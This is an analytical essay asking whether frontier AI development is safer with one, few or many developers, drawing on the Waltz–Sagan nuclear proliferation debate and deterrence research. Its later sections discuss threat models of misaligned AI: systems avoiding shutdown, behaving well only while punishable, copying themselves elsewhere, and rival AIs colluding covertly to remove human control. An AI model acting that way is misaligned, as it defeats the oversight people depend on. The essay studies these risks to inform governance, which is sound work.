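# Is frontier AI development safer in one developer's hands, a few, or many? The lessons of nuclear proliferation

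## The question and the nuclear debate behind it

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. At the end of 2026 there are a handful of them, nearly all private companies, and AI governance researchers disagree about whether one, a few or many would be safer. Concentrated development, with one or very few organisations at the frontier, means fewer developers who could make a fatal mistake and fewer rivals to hurry one another. Distributed development, with many organisations of similar capability, makes it harder for any of them to dominate the rest. Both arguments are about catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or permanent tyranny.

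Political scientists have argued over a similar question since 1981, when Kenneth Waltz proposed that the spread of nuclear weapons to more states might make the world more peaceful. Scott Sagan answered in the 1990s that it would make war more likely, including accidental war. Unlike the AI question, the nuclear one has been debated for decades, and its arguments can be tested against a record of crises. But nuclear weapons and AI are very different technologies, so an argument from the nuclear debate applies to AI only if its premises hold for AI too.

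### Four meanings of "concentrated"

People who call AI development concentrated may mean that there are few developers, that few states host them, that the leader is far ahead, or that few people have access to the best models. Development can become more concentrated by one of these measures and less by another, and much of the disagreement about concentration comes from people using different measures.

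The number of developers, the obvious measure, depends on how far behind the leader an organisation can be and still count. A cutoff of a month or two gives a smaller number than a cutoff of six months.

The number of AI developers can grow while the number of countries hosting them stays at one or two. Five companies in one country answer to one government, which can regulate them or take them over. A foreign rival may well see them as a single competitor.

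The size of the lead matters as well as the number of developers, because two developers could be a week apart or three years apart. *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a small lead might become a large one. By Cotra's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. If AI systems come to speed up AI research enormously, each month would bring far more progress than it does today, and the same few months would separate models of vastly different power. The size of that difference depends on how fast the feedback loop runs, which nobody knows.

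Access to frontier models is separate from the number of developers. A sole developer that sells its best model to anyone spreads capability more widely than five developers that keep theirs in-house. Access can also change within days while the list of developers stays the same. According to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, OpenAI offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day, with all paying ChatGPT users to follow shortly after. Access is widest for open-weight models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) anyone may download and run.

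### Four kinds of catastrophe

"Safer" needs taking apart too, because the number of developers may push different dangers in different directions.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue aims their developers did not intend and nobody can stop them. Any one developer could cause this, so each additional developer seems to add to the risk. Rivalry also adds to it because, as Cotra puts it, a tighter race leaves less slack for the work of keeping AI systems under control. But people will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, and if one company is far ahead of the rest, the only system good enough to check its model may be the model itself.

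Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to help make a biological weapon. The risk of misuse probably depends more on who has access to the systems than on how many developers there are. One developer that publishes its model weights creates a greater risk of misuse than ten that screen their customers carefully, although one careless firm among the ten would be enough to undo the others' precautions.

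The risk of war between states depends mostly on which states host the AI developers and how far ahead the leading state is. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI may consider a preventive attack to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. The number of AI companies the rival has matters little to that decision.

In a seizure of power, a company, a faction or a government uses AI to take control that nobody can take back. A large lead in few hands makes this possible. In Cotra's version, the police and the army depend on one company's AI, which the company has trained to be loyal to its chief executive. She considers keeping several companies level with one another as a remedy, but points out that this makes an AI takeover harder to prevent, because level companies race. Changing the number of developers can therefore lower one catastrophic risk and raise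 another. Anyone who says that one number is safer is making a judgment, stated or not, about how the two risks compare.

### The industry at the end of 2026

Three rankings from the second half of November 2026 put three different companies first.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. On 17 November, according to its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. On Arena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's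 Gemini 4 models held the top three places for 16 to 22 November, with Meta's Muse Wonder fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (IT Home). Arena measures what users like, which is not quite the same as ability. Google's top model also led Claude Fable 5.2 by only 24 points on the Elo scale, which by the usual formula means users would prefer Google's answer about 53 times in 100.

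So the lead is narrow, and it shifts. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50, against 58 for the leader. Three weeks later, a Google model scored 60. In October, four American companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta) and one Chinese company (Moonshot AI) each had the best score on at least one of the nine separate tests. The frontier therefore consists of a few developers in even fewer countries, with the United States in front and China behind it.

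*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Flagship open-weight releases since 2024 have mostly arrived two to six months after the proprietary models they matched. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives similar figures. It reports an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI and Mozilla's own estimate of 4.4 months, which is based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

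The gap in points depends heavily on the test. Artificial Analysis found Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader on its new index, compared with 3 on the old one. A model can also be three months behind in general ability but much further behind in a dangerous skill. Raschka calculated that Kimi K3, Moonshot's earlier model, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Yet Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tasks in a British and American study in July, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. The hacking score is probably more useful than the overall lag to a government worried about misuse.

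All these figures describe models the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. Outsiders therefore don't know how large the leader's lead is, which is important for any argument that depends on rivals knowing how far ahead or behind they are.

### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz (1981) argued that people who feared proliferation listed dangers without asking how likely they were. On what he took to be the common view, any nuclear state might fire its weapons in anger or by accident, so each new nuclear state adds to the danger. Waltz thought the record up to then was good. Seven states, counting India and Israel, had acquired the weapons in 35 years, and the great powers had not fought one another in that time. He found it odd that people expected future nuclear states to do to each other what the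 existing ones had never done.

Waltz's explanation was deterrence, which means preventing an act by threatening harm greater than the act's gain. A state that might lose its cities over a border province will leave the province alone, and he expected this to hold for small and new nuclear states as much as for the superpowers. He concluded that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons was "more to be welcomed than feared".

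Waltz attached two conditions to his claim that "more may be better". He wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, because rapid changes in international conditions can be unsettling. He also did not think more great powers would be better, because he held that a world with two is more peaceful than a world with several, since each of the two knows who threatens it and can judge the other's strength. He was relaxed about new nuclear states partly because he was sure they would not become great powers. He therefore favoured more holders under two clear leaders, rather than many equal holders.

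Waltz had company. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker argued for spreading the weapons selectively, to states that face a nuclear-armed adversary, and John Mearsheimer thought the world would be safer if Germany, Ukraine and Japan had them. Sagan believed that the critics of these optimists had found fault with particular cases and lacked a rival theory. He supplied one in the journal *International Security* in 1994, and again in 1995 in a book he wrote with Waltz, which took over the title of Waltz's essay. In his half of Sagan and Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), under the heading "More Will Be Worse", he set out three things that must hold before nuclear deterrence between two states is stable:

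1. There must be no preventive war during the transition, the period when one state has the weapons and its rival is still building them.
2. Both states must have second-strike capability, meaning forces that survive a surprise attack and can still retaliate. Being able to do terrible damage is not enough if the other side can destroy the means of doing it first.
3. The arsenals must not be prone to accidental or unauthorised use.

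Optimists expect new nuclear states to meet these requirements because doing so is plainly in their interest. Sagan replied that the actors are organisations, not states. Large organisations follow routines, focus on narrow measures of success and neglect the larger aim. Their units also compete with one another, so what serves a missile command may not serve the army, let alone the country. Military organisations have their own biases, such as a preference for offensive plans. Sagan thought that only strong civilian control keeps these biases in check, and he expected many future nuclear states to lack it.

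He tested the theory first on the United States, a hard case for him because its military is highly professional and under firm civilian control. If the problems turned up there, one should expect worse elsewhere. The long peace of the Cold War did not reassure him, and he compared it to a walk across thin ice. That two countries got across once is little evidence that the next one will.

Both men looked at the same history, but they disagreed about whether to treat the holder of a weapon as one calculating actor or as a collection of separate offices. Sagan's answer led him to see how states keep their weapons as part of the same question as how many states have them. Besides limiting the number of nuclear states, he wanted the United States and Russia to become more like the newest ones, with very small arsenals and with warheads stored apart from their missiles and controlled by civilians.

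### Where bombs and AI models differ

Both theories take for granted some facts about nuclear weapons that do not hold for AI models.

The plainest difference between AI models and nuclear weapons is that models can be copied. Anyone who copies a model's weights can copy them again, whereas a state that steals a warhead has only that one. In late October, the best models that anyone could download scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46, came out on 4 November, and from then on anyone with enough hardware could have a model of that level. The slow spread Waltz described, with a new member occasionally joining the nuclear club, has no equivalent here. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports a related limit of the analogy: several proposals would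 control advanced chips the way treaties control uranium, but the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls.

AI companies also earn their money by selling the public use of their models, which no government does with its warheads. The harm that worries Gibbons (2026) in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* occurs downstream, when customers use a released model maliciously at scale. Deterrence works on a few known holders who have a great deal to lose, but it is hard to see how it would work on an unknown person among millions of users.

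The holders also differ, because states built the bomb, while companies build most frontier models. A company has no territory to defend and no lawful means of retaliation, and unlike its government, it has no forces that could survive a first strike. Whether the deterrence argument applies to AI at all may therefore depend on how closely governments take charge of their companies.

The difference with the least precedent is that the model may act against its holder. A warhead can go off by mistake, but it has no aims. Cotra describes a case in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries both have aims their makers did not intend, and might cooperate to disempower both governments. In that case, adding a second holder would not balance the first.

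Another difference gets less attention but may matter as much as the others. Waltz thought nuclear rivals could relax about each other's technical progress, because a better missile on one side does not make the other side's missiles useless. He contrasted this with the *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906 whose guns made older battleships obsolete. Missiles do not have to fight other missiles, but AI systems may well have to contend with each other, for instance in finding and closing security holes. If they do, a better system would devalue older ones, and a second-best model would give its owner much less security than a second-best nuclear arsenal does.

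### For and against the comparison

Even so, Gibbons finds that the nuclear comparison is the most common of more than fifty analogies for AI. She notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress called for a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race for advanced AI. She thinks such analogies are leading to misguided policy, but she grants that this one draws attention to the danger of leaving enormous decisions to single individuals.

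Other critics, whose objections Hatz collects, add that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy, that it changes quickly, and that software is hard to detect and inspect. They also say that governments do not agree about the risks of AI the way they agreed about the bomb after Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the comparison. In her reading, the works she reviewed seldom depended on the two technologies being closely alike. They borrowed a vocabulary for strategic rivalry, which can also be used to describe precisely where AI departs from the nuclear case. They drew warnings from plans that failed. They used the bold proposals of the 1940s, such as international ownership of all dangerous nuclear activity, to show that serious people have considered ideas that ambitious before. On this view, it is useful even to find that a nuclear policy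 would plainly fail for AI.

Hatz's defence of the analogy as a source of ideas is sound, but her selection of works favoured it. She included only works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so writers who found the comparison useless were unlikely to be in her sample. Using the analogy to predict whether more developers would be safer requires stronger evidence, and that evidence is thin even on the nuclear side. Hatz cites a warning from Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the early attempts at international control of the bomb, that the history happened once and nobody can rerun it with more or fewer nuclear states.

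These objections apply more to Waltz's side of the nuclear debate than to Sagan's. Waltz's optimism rests on properties of nuclear weapons, such as their slow spread and the certainty of ruin for whoever provokes their use, and an AI model may have none of these properties. Much of Sagan's pessimism rests on how large organisations behave, and these include the companies that train frontier models. His argument about preventive war transfers less easily, because it depends on the habits of military officers and AI companies employ few officers.

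## Whether more holders deter one another

If several holders of a dangerous technology can hurt one another badly enough, they may all refrain from using it, and another holder would not necessarily make the world more dangerous. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, calls Waltz's 1981 essay the classic statement of this view for nuclear weapons. Each step of Waltz's argument depends on something that may or may not be true of AI.

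### How Waltz thought deterrence works

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Waltz distinguished deterrence from defence. A state defends itself by making an attack fail, as France hoped to do with the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts. It deters an attack by making sure the attacker would regret it. A state with purely deterrent forces can punish an attack but cannot stop one.

Waltz thought that states are more careful the more damage a war might do them, and nuclear weapons make that damage enormous. In 1853 and 1854, Britain and France expected an easy victory over Russia and blundered into the Crimean War with scant information and vague aims. Kennedy and Khrushchev were far more careful in 1962, during the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba. A war between nuclear states also becomes more dangerous as one side nears victory, because the losing side is then most likely to use its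 warheads. States can therefore safely fight only for small gains, which are seldom worth a war.

Nuclear weapons also remove a common motive for conquest. States have often taken land to be safer, because an army that defends in depth needs room to fall back, but a state that relies on nuclear retaliation doesn't need that room.

A threat works only if the other side believes it, and Waltz thought a defender's threats were easier to believe. A state usually cares more about keeping its own territory than its neighbour cares about taking it, and the neighbour knows this. He expected threats from small states to be especially believable, because such states could lose so much so quickly in a conventional war that an attacker could easily imagine them using the bomb.

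Finally, Waltz argued that the effects of a nuclear war are easier to predict than the outcome of a conventional one. He held that miscalculation causes wars, and that conventional wars invite it. In 1914, Germany and France both hoped for victory even though they thought their forces were about even. Predicting what a nuclear war would do takes only a rough count of the warheads that might get through, because the decision is the same whether they would destroy two cities or ten.

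The usual objection is that retaliating would be senseless. Destroying an enemy's cities after he has struck gains nothing and invites further strikes, so a ruthless attacker might gamble that the victim will hold back. Waltz replied that the attacker would be risking his own country on the victim's restraint, and that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to stop him. A few weapons are therefore enough, as long as nobody can be certain of destroying them all. In 1962, the US Tactical Air Command promised to destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee the rest. Waltz suggested that a small nuclear state might deploy ten real weapons and ten dummies, so that its enemies would have to guess which were real.

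Waltz thought deterrence protects only what is clearly a state's own and vital to it. That excluded disputed land, such as the territories Israel occupied, and places where neither great power had much at stake. He thought deterrence also requires leaving the other side a way out. Waltz believed nuclear weapons would almost surely have deterred Hitler in the 1930s, but he was less sure they would have deterred him in 1945, when Hitler had nothing left to lose. He concluded that no country would press a nuclear state to the point of decisive defeat.

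### Two great powers and a slow spread

Waltz's argument depends on both of his conditions, that there be only two great powers and that nuclear weapons spread slowly.

When there are several great powers, a state's safety depends on allies who may desert it, so any estimate of its strength includes a guess about their loyalty. When there are only two, each relies mostly on its own forces, which are easier to count. Waltz expected there to be only two great powers even in a world of ten to eighteen nuclear states, because small arsenals do not combine into a large one. Using nuclear weapons may be suicide, and no government will share that decision with another, so an alliance of lesser nuclear states cannot become a third great power.

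A slow spread gives states time to get used to the weapons and learn what they can no longer do. Waltz thought American policy against proliferation was wrong, but he also opposed promoting the spread, which he said would replace one extreme policy with another.

### While only some states are armed

Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, made the bolder claim that nuclear war between two states becomes impossible once every state has the bomb. They assumed that a conflict may turn nuclear when only one side is armed, but that fear of retaliation prevents this when both are. Since the danger comes only from these unequal pairs, the chance of a conflict turning nuclear first rises as the weapons spread, then falls to zero once every state has them.

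If n out of N states have the bomb, there are n × (N − n) unequal pairs, in which one state has the bomb and the other doesn't. This number rises until half the states are armed. With 9 nuclear states in a world of about 190, there are 9 × 181 = 1,629 unequal pairs, and a tenth nuclear state makes it 1,800. If all unequal pairs were equally likely to fight, each new nuclear state would add to the danger until about 95 states had the bomb.

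"Selective" proliferation, the term in the paper's title, avoids this problem. If a state's only serious enemy already has the bomb, arming that state removes the unequal pair most likely to fight and adds only other unequal pairs with little to fight about. That is a reasonable argument for particular cases, but it doesn't support general spread. The prediction of zero risk when every state is armed also follows directly from the assumption about armed pairs, which leaves no room for accidents.

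### Counting wars between nuclear states

*Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) calls the absence of direct great-power conflict the defining feature of international politics since 1945. Some scholars credit nuclear weapons for this. Fogarty, writing about the superpowers' nuclear relationship, warned that before 1914 people could have credited alliances and the balance of power for Europe's peace in much the same way.

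Political scientists have tried to test whether nuclear states deter one another by comparing pairs of states. For every pair in every year, they record whether neither, one or both had nuclear weapons, then use regression to test whether that predicts war. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, found that disputes and wars were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war dropped steeply when both did.

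Bell and Miller (2015) pointed out in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* that the earlier work implied pairs of nuclear states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war, which is an implausibly steep drop. Using methods they considered more appropriate, they found no significant difference in war or lesser conflict.

But the nuclear pairs in Rauchhaus's data fought no wars. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports none in 805 pair-years, compared with 62 in 454,814 pair-years among all other pairs. A regression of this kind selects the effect size that makes the data most probable. If nuclear pairs never fought, a thousandfold reduction in war fits well, a millionfold reduction fits slightly better and a billionfold one better still. So there is no best estimate, and the reported figure depends more on the software than on the actual effect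 of nuclear weapons.

Beiser-McGrath showed that the standard statistical correction for an empty cell can fail badly when both wars and nuclear pairs are rare. In the simplest case, the correction amounts to adding half a case to each cell of the table. No wars in 805 pair-years then becomes half a war in 806, which makes nuclear pairs appear several times more likely to fight than other pairs. Different methods applied to the same empty cell have therefore found a huge pacifying effect, no significant effect, and an effect in the wrong direction.

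The absence of war between nuclear-armed states is weak evidence that the weapons deter. Other pairs of states fought about one war per 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars, so there would be about a 90% chance of no wars even if nuclear weapons made no difference. But many nuclear pairs are serious rivals and might have fought more often than average without the bomb. At thirty times the average rate, one would expect about three wars, and the chance of none would be less than 4%. Whether the nuclear peace is strong evidence of deterrence therefore depends on how often these states would have fought without the weapons, which nobody can observe.

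A single case could also reverse the result. India and Pakistan were both nuclear powers when they fought at Kargil in Kashmir in 1999. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) note in *No paradox here?* that the fighting reached 1,000 battle deaths, the usual threshold for a war. Counting Kargil as a war would give a rate of one war in 805 pair-years, about nine times the average.

More data of the same kind would not help much. Bailo and Goldsmith assembled 566,221 pair-years from 1954 to 2010, but only 1,115 of them involve two nuclear states, and these come from just 44 pairs. The United States and Russia account for 57 of those pair-years, which are far from independent observations. Of the 44 pairs, 25 had no recorded conflict, including allies such as Britain and France. Most of the non-nuclear pairs are countries such as Tanzania and Turkey, which had little reason or opportunity to fight each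 other.

Small samples are a problem in related debates too. In a dispute over whether the state with more warheads wins nuclear crises, *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, objected that Matthew Kroenig had only 20 crises but analysed 52 observations, having entered each one twice.

### Peace at the top, conflict lower down

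Even if nuclear weapons prevent large wars, they may encourage smaller ones. The surer two states are that neither will start a nuclear war, the safer they may feel fighting below that level. Scholars call this the stability-instability paradox. Rauchhaus found support for it, and so did Kroenig and Trager (2015). Their *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* reported that conventional conflict was substantially more likely where the nuclear balance was more stable.

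Bailo and Goldsmith doubted such comparisons and looked at three pairs of rivals separately. For each, they built an artificial pair from non-nuclear pairs, weighted so that its level of conflict matched the real pair's before both states had the bomb. They used its later level of conflict to estimate what would have happened if the two rivals had not both acquired the bomb. The artificial pair for India and Pakistan was mostly a mix of Egypt and Israel (57%) and Greece and Turkey (32%).

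Bailo and Goldsmith date Pakistan's bomb to 1990, and after that year conflict between India and Pakistan rose well above the twin's level. Conflict between China and India did not rise after India's bomb, and conflict between North Korea and the United States fell below the prediction, although the data cover only four years after North Korea's first test. Only India and Pakistan fit the paradox, and Bailo and Goldsmith point out that scholars became interested in this pair because it seemed to support the paradox.

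Two recent papers add evidence but don't settle the question. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed Bell and Miller's evidence that nuclear states start more disputes and found that it depended heavily on pooling all pairs of states. A deterrent effect did hold up, with other states less likely to target nuclear states in military disputes. That supports Waltz's mechanism, but the finding isn't specific to war between two nuclear states. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, added a measure of indirect conflict, in which states fight through others, and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it.

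Together, these findings are decent evidence that nuclear weapons make other states more careful, but very weak evidence about how much they reduce the chance of a major war. Knopf adds that social scientists prefer the theory that is right more often, but a government using Waltz's theory to decide whether to let a weapon spread has to ask what happens when the theory is wrong, because a few of those cases could be nuclear wars.

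### A hostile state with strong AI

Deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker, the attacker believes the victim will retaliate, the attacker fears that retaliation, and the victim's forces survive to carry it out. All four conditions hold fairly well between the United States and China, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. If one of them used AI to shut down the other's power grid, the victim could threaten to retaliate with forces it has had for decades. Its own AI would add little to that threat, and a fifth or sixth developer in the same country would add nothing.

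But AI could weaken existing nuclear deterrence. Waltz thought the only technical advance that could disturb the nuclear balance was a breakthrough in shooting down missiles. AI research might produce such a breakthrough, or a way to track the submarines and mobile launchers that are supposed to survive a first strike. Cotra thinks it plausible that a company with sole access to a vast superintelligent workforce could quickly develop weapons that threaten even the US military. A second developer close behind would reduce this danger only if its AI could produce countermeasures in time.

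An attacker who uses computer networks is harder to identify than one who uses missiles, because the attack can start anywhere. Waltz argued that no state would risk an anonymous nuclear attack, since none could be sure of staying unidentified. His argument relies on there being few suspects, so more holders weaken deterrence by making the attacker harder to identify. If dozens of states, companies and private groups had AI capable of the same attack, each could reasonably hope to escape blame, and victims would be more likely to punish the wrong one.

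Most of what a state could gain from AI also falls below the level at which anyone would threaten nuclear war. A state could use AI to steal industrial designs, manipulate a market or read a rival's diplomatic cables, and the victim could not credibly threaten a nuclear response. The finding about indirect conflict suggests that rivals in a stable nuclear balance may put much of their effort into such actions.

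A state's AI models might survive an attack, because model weights are easy to copy and hide. But the large data centres that run the models at scale are fixed and conspicuous, and a state that lost them could do much less with its models. Some strategists propose exploiting this weakness through MAIM, a regime in which states threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. MAIM relies on AI programmes being easy to damage, which is close to the opposite of what Waltz wanted for nuclear forces.

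Of the steps in Waltz's argument, the one about judging rivals' strength applies least well to AI, because there is no equivalent of counting warheads. Companies keep their best models private for a time, and public tests give conflicting results about who leads. A government may believe that a lead of a few months is decisive when it is not, or miss one that is, which is closer to the situation in 1914 than to the Cold War.

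Counted by country, frontier AI has something like the two-power structure he favoured. But developers can pool computing power and research in a way that nuclear states cannot pool warheads, so an alliance of weaker developers might overtake the leader, and guesses about who will ally with whom would matter again. Frontier AI does not meet his other condition, a slow pace, because developers release more capable models several times a year.

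### A terrorist with a released model

Deterrence mostly fails against a terrorist who downloads an open-weight model and uses it to help make a biological weapon. The developer has no record of what someone does with the model on their own hardware, and an outbreak may not look like an attack at first. The threat of punishment does not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or is confident of never being found, even though governments would certainly want to punish the culprit and their police and armies would probably survive to do it.

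Waltz argued that even rulers who seem reckless can be deterred, because they want to keep a country to rule. He noted that Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, whom people often called irrational, became cautious when others threatened their hold on power. Some armed groups also hold territory or depend on supporters, and threats against those may deter them, but a small cell or a lone attacker has nothing comparable to lose.

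Governments could instead try to deter whoever supplied the model. A developer has a known address, assets and executives who fear the courts, so the threat of heavy liability might make it more careful about what it releases. This approach uses the law to deter companies one at a time. It works less well on a developer in a country whose courts won't cooperate, and it does nothing about weights that are already public.

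Adding holders gives no protection against terrorists. Ten developers with equally capable models deter a terrorist no more than one does, and if any of the ten releases its weights, the terrorist can run that model himself.

### A misaligned system

A misaligned AI system is a harder case, because it is unclear what would count as punishing it. The obvious candidates are shutting it down, deleting it or retraining it. Early on, these threats are more credible than nuclear retaliation, since the developer loses little by carrying them out. They can also work on a system that doesn't feel fear. A system that pursues an aim over a long period has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the aim afterwards.

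By the same reasoning, the system has a motive to behave well only while it can still be punished. It might copy itself elsewhere, or wait until people depend on it too much to turn it off. Deterrence would then delay a loss of control without preventing it. The delay would be useful, especially if developers used it to find the problem, but they could learn very little from the system's good behaviour during that time.

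A deeper difficulty is that a threat works only if the other side does better by holding back, as Waltz's discussion of Hitler in 1945 illustrates. The Soviet Union could expect to survive if it did not attack, but a misaligned system can expect its developer to replace it within months however well it behaves, and to retrain it at once if the developer discovers its aims. The system may therefore have little to lose by acting. Developers could in principle promise to spare a system that admitted to different aims, but the system would need a reason to believe them.

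The culprit may also be hard to identify. If thousands of copies of an AI are at work in many companies, an investigator may see the damage without knowing which copy caused it, or whether a person gave the order. Deterrence also requires the means of punishment to survive an attack. Cotra expects that every country's military will eventually depend wholly on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the AI that needs shutting down also guards the means of shutting it down, there is no second-strike capability against it.

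### Rival AI systems as a check

Some people who favour distributed development expect several developers' AI systems to check one another by stopping attacks, without needing to threaten anyone. In Waltz's terms, this is defence. Cotra compares it to police needing cars to catch criminals in cars. Developers already use AI to find and patch flaws in important software. She expects that auditors will need it against faster and subtler fraud, and police against armed drones.

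Defence avoids most of the problems that deterrence has with AI. A patched computer resists a terrorist and a hostile state equally well, and the defender doesn't need to know who the attacker is or what he fears. Defence can also work against a misaligned system that threats wouldn't deter. If one developer's model tries to escape, a rival's model might detect the attempt and help people contain it. A sole developer couldn't rely on its own model for this if that model were the one trying to escape.

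Whether AI developers can deter one another depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how capable a defender must be to stop an attacker of a given capability. If a defender needs only half the attacker's capability, even a clearly inferior model can hold off the best one, and several developers of roughly similar strength protect everyone quite well. If it needs twice the attacker's capability, equal rivals cannot stop each other, and every additional developer is another possible source of an attack that nobody can block.

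The balance between attack and defense probably differs greatly from one field to another. In software, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and defenders can look first, with full access to the code. But someone has to install the fix on every machine, while an attacker needs only one that was missed. Biology looks worse for the defender, because a disease can spread within weeks, while making and distributing a vaccine takes months. More intelligence on the defending side shortens only some of that time.

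It also matters who has the better model. In the British and American tests of hacking ability in July, the best Chinese open-weight model scored less than half the average of the top US models. A gap like that gives defenders time to find flaws with better tools than most attackers have. This protection depends on unequal access, with responsible users getting the best models first. If every developer released its weights immediately, attackers and defenders would have the same models from the start.

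A large gap between developers is also dangerous, because nobody may be able to check a leader that is far enough ahead. Cotra considers keeping several companies level, and also a rule that AI companies must sell any model they use internally to any buyer. Such a rule would give many organisations the means to defend themselves even if only one developer could train the best model, so there could be many capable defenders without many developers.

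Defence is also more likely than deterrence to lead to an arms race. Waltz argued that nuclear rivals could stop building at some point, because a state that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains nothing from more warheads. But when forces are meant to fight other forces, each side must keep comparing its own with its rival's, and he thought this made arms races difficult or impossible to avoid. AI systems that protect people from other AI systems are forces of this second kind, so a developer that relies on its model to hold off a rival's never reaches a point where its model is good enough.

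All this assumes that the systems would oppose one another. Cotra warns that the systems running rival militaries might cooperate instead. They would not need to share a goal, because each might do better by helping to remove human control and dividing the gains than by serving its government. She thinks the risk is real partly because developers are likely to train such systems in broadly similar ways.

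Similar training can make a second system much less useful as a check on the first, even if the two never make a deal. Suppose, for illustration, that two developers' systems each have a 10% chance of being badly misaligned. If the failures are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 1%, so the second system is a valuable check. If both developers use the same method and any failure comes from that method, the systems fail together and the chance stays at 10%. If the correlation between the failures is one half, the chance is 5.5%, so more than half of the danger remains.

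To actually collude, the systems would need to communicate without people noticing, agree on terms and trust each other to keep them. Human conspirators find that hard, and developers can make it harder for AI systems by rewarding one that exposes another. But if two systems could inspect each other's code or weights, each might be able to verify what the other would do, which human conspirators can't.

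If the systems came into conflict with one another, human support might decide the outcome, even if people alone could not defeat any of them. This is perhaps the most hopeful form of the argument, but it requires that at least one system side with people and that people be able to tell which one. Two developers who train their models in quite different ways are probably more useful for this than ten who use the same method.

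## Whether a lead provokes preventive attack

Deterrence can only work once both sides can hurt each other. There is an earlier period when one state is about to become much stronger and its rival can still stop it. Sagan's first requirement for stable deterrence was that this period pass without a preventive war. Preventive war differs from pre-emption, which is a response to an attack that seems imminent. If a state that is behind in AI is tempted to attack a rival with a large lead, a world with one dominant developer may be dangerous to reach, even if it might be safe afterwards.

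### Why a promise of restraint fails

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would nearly always prefer some settlement to fighting. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states so often fail to reach one. One reason he gave is that a state may be unable to bind itself to the terms, which political scientists call a commitment problem. Robert Powell showed in 2006 that a large, fast shift in power can create this problem and lead to war even when neither side is mistaken about the other.

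Suppose two equally strong states dispute something worth 100, and each can expect to hold half of it. A war would cost each of them 20. One of them is about to grow stronger, after which the other could hold only 20. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 50 − 20 = 30, which beats the 20 it would have later. The rising state also expects only 30 from a war, so it would gladly promise to leave its rival 45 and keep 55. Both would be better off. But once it is stronger, nothing stops it from taking 80, and its rival knows this. The declining state therefore attacks, provided that

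L > C

where L is the loss it expects from the shift in power (here 50 − 20 = 30) and C is what the war costs it (here 20).

In practice, a state can't be sure that the shift is coming or that an attack would prevent it. If p is the chance that the rival is really about to pull ahead, and s is the chance that an attack would stop it, the condition becomes

p × s × L > C

In the example, an attack that is certain to work makes sense only if the state is more than 67% sure of the shift. If the attack has an 80% chance of working, the state needs to be more than 83% sure. Even when a state is right to be 85% sure, about one in seven such attacks will target a harmless rival.

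The more a state expects to lose from a shift in power, the less certain of the shift it has to be to justify a war. A state that fears for its survival might put that loss at 200, and then a 10% chance of the shift is enough to justify a war in which it would lose 20. Against a nuclear-armed rival, it might lose 150 in the war and would have to be 75% sure of the shift.

Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued in 2014 that states usually choose whether to become more powerful, for instance by starting a weapons programme. If rivals could see every programme perfectly, preventive wars would hardly happen. A state would not start a programme that was sure to provoke an attack, and nobody would attack over one whose effect was too small to justify a war. The danger comes from programmes that a state can hide, because the state may gamble on not being caught and its rival may attack on suspicion.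 Their main case was Iraq in 2003, where the United States went to war over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

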